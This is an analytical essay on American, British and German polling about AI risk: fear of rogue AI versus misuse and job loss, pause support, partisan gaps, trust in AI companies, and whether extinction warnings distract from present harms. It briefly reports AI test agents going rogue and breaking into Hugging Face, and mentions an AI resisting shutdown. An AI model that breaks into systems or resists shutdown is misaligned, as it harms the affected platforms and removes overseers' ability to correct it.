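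In that survey, fewer than half of people feared rogue AI, whereas CBS News found that most did. OpenAI's agents carried out their hack between the two surveys, which may have raised the later figure. The method probably matters too, because a person working through 20 harms can easily skip one that would worry her if a pollster asked about it directly.

Job loss worried more people than either misuse or rogue AI did. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a July 2026 article by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, reports the same pattern. When voters had to choose which worried them more, they leaned towards AI disrupting the economy over AI falling out of human control.

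Anthropic observes that the most common fears tend to be near-term and concrete, which may be part of the explanation. People don't necessarily expect to be harmed themselves, though. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

One person can also hold both the economic fear and the fear of machines. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His greatest concern was job losses, including his own, and he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. If a poll made him choose one fear, he would presumably choose the economic one.

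### Stop, slow down or carry on

Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, and at most 23 percent chose one of the other two options.

A pause looked more popular in a Politico poll two weeks earlier. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Forty-eight percent said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Politico's question had no option for slowing down, which many who chose a pause would probably have taken. Likely voters in the AI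 Policy Institute's June poll similarly moved away from a ban when the alternative was guardrails.

Respondents to the Politico poll also rated the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent moderate. The Express Tribune rounds the 63 percent total up to "about two-thirds", but only 37 percent chose one of the two stronger answers. "Moderate" is hard to interpret, since one person might use it for a 2 percent chance of extinction and another for a 30 percent chance.

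*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. This question didn't mention any remedy, so the answers don't show whether the 64 percent would prefer a slowdown, a pause or a ban.

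People who think AI can be designed to be benevolent may also want companies to slow down, because good design takes time. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this delays development, and 9 percent were opposed. People could support such standards because they expect developers to succeed in making AI safe, or because they doubt developers will try without the standards.

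### Before and after the rogue agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's test agents went rogue and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month. The CBS News, Politico, AP-NORC and later Quinnipiac polls all appeared after both events. Testing whether their high numbers reflect the public's reaction to these events requires answers to the same questions from before July.

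Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The pessimists' share rose by 11 points, but all the increase came before the break-in. Much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no view, since that group shrank by 7 points while the optimists lost only 4. Between March and September, the pessimists' share fell by 2 points. If the September poll was as precise as the March one, that change has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so a real rise of more than 3 points is unlikely.

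A second survey series, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers the months just before the events. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked a probability-based panel in February and March, and again between 16 June and 19 July, what effect AI will have on the United States over the next ten years. Forty-two percent expected a negative effect in the first wave and 39 percent in the second, which is not a significant change.

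Most respondents took part in both waves. Among these 1,241 people, the share expecting a negative effect fell by 1.4 points, again not significantly. The survey could detect a real shift, because opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same period. General pessimism about AI therefore seems to have been steady as the summer began. Fieldwork ended in July, too early to capture much reaction to the break-in or any to the resignation.

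Complaints about the pace of AI were also common before the events. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in September. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. If Pew's unsure respondents had been made to choose and had split like the rest, its figure would have been 75 percent (63 / 84), and September's 64 percent would look like a fall. If none of them had chosen "too quickly", there would have been no real change, so neither assumption produces a rise after the events.

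These results count against a large increase in general pessimism, but they can't rule out an increase in fear of rogue AI. A person could read about the break-in, become afraid for humanity's future and still expect AI to be useful at work. Quinnipiac's March poll found 80 percent concerned about AI in general, but that question is too different to serve as a baseline for the 73 percent concerned about human survival. The forced-choice question also lacks a baseline, so the 33 percent who chose autonomous agents in September could be up from 20 percent in June or down from 40 percent.

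Even if there were a clear jump, researchers could not tell which event had caused it, because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development in the same weeks and candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections. Re-interviewing the Annenberg respondents would at least show whose minds had changed. Asking them what they had heard about the break-in would also help, although people who follow AI news closely may already have been more worried.

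Comparisons over longer periods show different trends. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to about four in ten. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that since 2023, concern about AI ending the human race has risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. General worry about AI and concern about extinction may have changed in different directions, particularly as people became used to chatbots.

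### Party, age and knowledge

In 2023, conservatives were if anything slightly more concerned about extinction than liberals, so the partisan gap is new. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view, though YouGov's figures don't show whether they did. The Rutgers survey found a similar reversal in people's confidence in AI.

The gap depends heavily on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has one of the widest gaps in the table below, and Anthropic's survey has one of the narrowest. The columns for the Politico poll show people who voted for Kamala Harris and for Donald Trump in 2024.

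| What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Developers should pause AI (Politico, September 2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
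| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September 2026) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Worried about job loss (Anthropic, late 2025) | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 41% | 36% | 5 |

The two Quinnipiac rows come from a single question. Most Republicans are concerned about AI, but fewer are *very* concerned, so reporting only the strongest answer nearly doubles the gap between the parties. Anthropic likewise found that Americans disagreed mainly in how strongly they held their views. But the wide gaps on pace and regulation suggest that the parties also differ on what to do about AI. On every question in the table, a majority or a large minority of Republicans gave the worried answer.

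Younger adults tend to be more pessimistic about AI than older adults. In Annenberg's summer wave, 47 percent of people under 30 expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Fortune reports that people under 30 were also more concerned than those aged 60 and over in the AP-NORC poll. Worry about jobs probably explains some of the difference. In March, 81 percent of Generation Z (born in 1997 or later) told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, compared with 57 percent of people born before 1946.

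Generation Z also objects more to some government uses of AI. It opposed letting the military select targets with AI by 69 percent to 24, while the oldest group supported this by 47 percent to 32. Not everyone considers the military's use of AI to be misuse, but it is a case of people using AI to kill. Concern about AI in general showed no steady trend with age. In the same poll, 78 percent of Generation Z, 82 percent of baby boomers and 72 percent of the oldest group were very or somewhat concerned.

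In the March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more excited about it than people who said they knew hardly anything, and more of them were very concerned (half, compared with 31 percent). Of those who claimed a great deal of knowledge, 44 percent were excited and 79 percent concerned, so at least 23 percent were both (44 + 79 − 100). The minimum for all adults is 15 percent. In Bryson Gillette's survey, by contrast, many of the people who wanted superhuman AI developed quickly claimed to be experts. Both findings could be right if people who follow AI closely hold stronger opinions in both directions.

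### Britain and Germany

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* examined opinion after a week of similar warnings in Britain and found that worry was rising. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that the concerns are mainly about privacy and trust, and that half of Britons still use AI every week. Privacy depends largely on what companies, governments and criminals do with personal data, so worry about privacy is closer to fear of misuse than to fear of losing control of AI.

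The German survey by Brauner and colleagues remains the better comparison with Quinnipiac's forced choice. Its respondents rated each danger separately and also put criminal misuse ahead of loss of control. This suggests that the American preference is not peculiar to Americans or just a product of the forced choice. But the Germans answered well before the July break-in, and they were asked about misuse by criminals, while Quinnipiac asked about harmful use by anyone.

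### Human control, even of a better machine

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, but only about half did to promoting innovation. People rated each aim separately, so the poll does not show how much innovation they would give up for more control. It also does not show whether they meant control over a superintelligence or over the software at their workplace.

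One question in Quinnipiac's March poll came closer to testing whether people would accept a good AI that nobody could overrule. Quinnipiac asked respondents to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Three percent would rely solely on the AI, 14 percent solely on a human, and 81 percent wanted both.

O'Neill attributes this to a lack of trust in AI. But a patient who trusted the AI completely could still reasonably want both readings, on the assumption that two opinions are better than one. The combination was attractive because it seemed to have no downside. However, a less accurate doctor who overrules a more accurate machine will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Telling respondents that human review would lead to more missed cancers would show how many would accept less accuracy in exchange for human oversight.

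People were also reluctant to take orders from AI. Eighty percent told Quinnipiac they would be unwilling to have an AI program as a direct supervisor that assigned their tasks and schedules, and 15 percent were willing. The question did not describe the program as fair or competent, so some of the 80 percent may have imagined an unfair or incompetent supervisor.

### Whether people trust the makers

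The benevolent-design view depends on AI's makers choosing to give it good aims, and few Americans seem confident that they will. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had "not so much", 21 percent had some, and 3 percent had a lot.

In Anthropic's survey, only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about developing and using AI. No institution on the list scored lower, although trust was nearly as low for state and local government (19 percent), the federal government (20 percent) and international bodies (20 percent). Respondents trusted independent experts most, at 43 percent. The result is more credible because Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry.

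The distrust predates the summer's events. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share answering no rose from 37 to 47 percent, while the share answering yes stayed at 5 percent and the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54 to 46 percent. The new critics were probably people who previously had no opinion, since the companies had very few supporters to lose.

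People can distrust AI companies without believing that they will build AI badly. Some may distrust them over privacy, electricity bills or politics. Others may think that a company's engineers are able to build a well-behaved AI but that the public should decide how it is used. Pollsters could test this directly by asking whether people expect a particular company to give its AI aims that are good for humanity, and whether any doubts are about the company's motives or its competence. People who doubt its motives may fear misuse by the company itself, while those who doubt its competence have more reason to fear an AI that nobody can control. In the September poll, at least 26 percent of adults both had little or no trust in the leaders and worried more about human misuse than about autonomous agents (74 + 52 − 100).

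Many people want rules that would make companies behave better. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 percent of respondents put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, and 44 percent chose putting safety before growth. Independent watchdogs with real power came next at 29 percent, and 27 percent chose slowing development for safety. Liability makes carelessness expensive, so it could give even a selfish company a reason to build AI well. It works less well for the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

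About 6 percent of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted AI companies more than other respondents did and were much less inclined to want development slowed or stopped. But 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, about the same as in the whole sample (71 percent).

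## Why some people reject extinction warnings, and what the warnings do to opinion

In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, most Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but some people reject such warnings. Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, studied their reasons in 2023, using a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published that May. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

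On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults recruited through Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. Fifty-nine percent agreed with it, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. Disagreement was highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, though a majority of them supported the statement.

Agreement doesn't show that people expect extinction. When respondents estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent and the median was 15 percent, while a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up to 26 percent. A person can agree with the statement while putting the chance at 1 percent, or disagree while putting it at 15 percent if they think nuclear war is likelier.

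### Why 342 people disagreed

In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 other Americans on Prolific whether they agreed and why. The researchers then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, sometimes placing one answer under several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
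| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

Many people objected to the comparison in the statement. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Because 7.9 percent said both that other problems matter more and that AI is not a threat yet, 49.7 percent (36 + 21.6 − 7.9) gave at least one of these reasons. About half of the disagreement was therefore at least partly about priorities or timing. A person can raise either objection and still accept that AI may one day be dangerous.

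Younger respondents were more likely than those above the median age of 30 to put other problems first (43 percent compared with 28 percent). Rethink Priorities wants a larger sample to confirm the difference.

About 30 people gave human control as their reason. Many thought that an AI can only do what people program it to do, and a smaller number trusted regulation. One asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. Another expressed something close to the benevolent-design view, that AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways". The researchers had no separate category for good design, so it accounts for an unknown part of the 8.8 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of all 1,101 respondents expressed confidence in either control or design.

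Whether more people doubted AI's abilities than trusted in control depends on whether "not yet" answers count as doubt. Only 17 to 19 people said that AI is incapable of such harm or lacks a body, often because they thought it would have no consciousness or emotions. Adding those who said "not yet" brings the share to between 22 and 27 percent, well above the share who trusted in control. But most of the "not yet" answers were about present AI. One person couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably, but Siri's limits in 2023 are a poor reason to doubt its successors.

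Rethink Priorities warns that these reasons may be rationalisations that people produce afterwards to make sense of a reaction they can't fully explain. A person may also have several reasons but mention only one, so answering it may not change their mind. For example, someone who learns why an advanced AI might resist a shutdown could still dismiss the warning because it sounds like a film. Researchers could test whether answering objections changes opinions by giving a random half of the sceptics a reply to their objection and then asking everyone again.

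The counts also miss unstated reasons, because the researchers coded only what each answer explicitly contained. Many people said that AI would not cause extinction without giving a reason, and some of them may have assumed that humans would control it.

### Agreement since 2023

Other researchers have used the same sentence, and agreement has ranged from about 40 to 96 percent. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, list a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. In March 2026 they surveyed people attending a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent agreed before the talk and 96 percent afterwards. These figures don't show a trend, because voters, students and people who choose to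 attend a talk about extinction are such different groups.

YouGov's repeated question is more useful because it was asked both before and after the statement. In April 2023, before the statement, 46 percent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). That November, 43 percent of a sample of 1,989 were (YouGov, 2023). Given rounding and weighting, the 3-point fall could be chance, but there is no sign that the statement produced a lasting rise. Concern did increase in YouGov's polling after March 2025, though conservatives were no more concerned in September 2026 than in 2023.

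More general unease about AI changed differently. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It was 52 percent again in June 2026.

In Britain, the warnings coincided with a clearer change. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* reports that 17 percent of Britons in 2023 chose AI as one of up to three likely causes of human extinction, up from 7 percent in February 2022. No other cause gained. However, ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, and using it may have influenced people more than any open letter did.

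### Agreeing with a warning without worrying much

In April 2023, weeks before the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked separately how much respondents worried about AI in their daily lives and how likely they thought extinction was.

Seventy-two percent of adults worried only a little or not at all. Yet 51 percent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while 25 percent opposed it, and 70 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Therefore, among all adults, at least 23 percent (51 + 72 − 100) supported a pause and at least 42 percent (70 + 72 − 100) wanted a regulator without worrying much. These attitudes are compatible, just as people can want strict rules for aircraft maintenance while rarely thinking about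 crashes.

Expecting extinction also predicted daily worry less strongly than expecting AI to do more harm than good overall. Elsey and Moss suggest that job losses and similar harms are easier to imagine, and that people may dwell on these harms because they feel able to do something about them. Only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent picked nuclear war.

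In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and found that 44 percent worried about AI at least a fair amount in their daily lives, up from 28 percent two years earlier. Most of the increase had come by the summer of 2024.

In mid-2026, far more voters still thought AI was likely to cause human extinction than considered it a top issue. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction likely, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. "Don't care" is too harsh a description, because voters could list only two issues and might have chosen prices and health care. Many may also have no idea which candidate would make extinction less likely.

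### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Extinction warnings may do less damage than their critics fear if they change few people's priorities. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes it as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Part of the critics' case is that the more people think about extinction, the less they will care about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

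Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested that prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, balanced for gender and ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans.

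One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

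| What people rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1–5) | – | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (1–5) | – | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines made extinction seem a little more possible. An effect of 0.28 is 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale. Six of the seven figures in the last three rows are positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had also distracted people.

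The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its estimate was +0.11 (*p* = 0.45), which implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true effect there was probably between −0.18 and +0.40. A fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. Still, the paper's title is more definite than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

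They also found that people considered immediate harms likelier than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. But the main ratings measured capability, likelihood and impact, not worry. People rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which is hard to take literally when one of the outcomes is human extinction. This resembles the strange answers in the German survey of 71 scenarios.

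A more serious limit of the design is that a survey participant can give two dangers a 9 without taking anything from either, while critics of extinction warnings are largely concerned with limited resources, such as research money, front-page space and legislators' time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in the first two experiments, but their conclusion rests on the ratings. A single set of five headlines is also weak exposure compared with years of news coverage. The experiments are good evidence that people can take in a warning about extinction and still care about discrimination, but they provide no evidence about how a parliament would divide its time.

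Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey had similar results. About half of the respondents rated their agreement with several positions on AI from −3 to +3. Average agreement was 1.4 for concern about bias and privacy, 1.2 for the view that AI poses significant danger, and −0.3 for speeding up AI development. People who agreed with one of the first two positions tended to agree with the other and to reject faster development, so they were not just agreeing with everything. The dispute between those who stress ethics and those who stress extinction seems to be mainly among professionals.

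### The case for campaigning on jobs and children

Even if extinction warnings do no harm, they may be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction but advise campaigners to talk about harms closer to people's everyday lives. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

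A June 2025 survey polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low on the public's list of important problems, but 60 percent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

In October 2025 they also tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Weapons of mass destruction,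 the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, did moderately well.

The ranking is only relative, so Trippenbach and colleagues go too far in calling existential risk "ineffective". Three messages are also a small sample for each theme, and a single odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. The test did not measure actions such as signing a petition or calling a politician, and the focus groups give a reason to doubt that people would take them. Jobs was the best theme, but although people in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, they rarely connected their own with politics and often saw it as their responsibility to retrain.

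The psychological argument has weaker evidence behind it than the polling does. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that fear of death or the other mechanisms explains how people react to AI warnings. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the public. They argue that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, a vivid AI disaster could make warnings about extinction more effective.

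Some people do respond to the argument itself. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares compared answers from the same 89 people before and after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

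Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and the audience may have wanted to please him after listening for an hour. Above all, everyone there had chosen to come. The result is compatible with the message test, because an argument can persuade people who hear it out and still be a bad way to attract an audience.

Campaigning on concrete harms may not produce the laws that campaigners want. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could achieve nothing beyond parental controls. Even mandatory testing would have to cover more than the harm that prompted it, since a test of how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager would not show whether it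 would resist being shut down.
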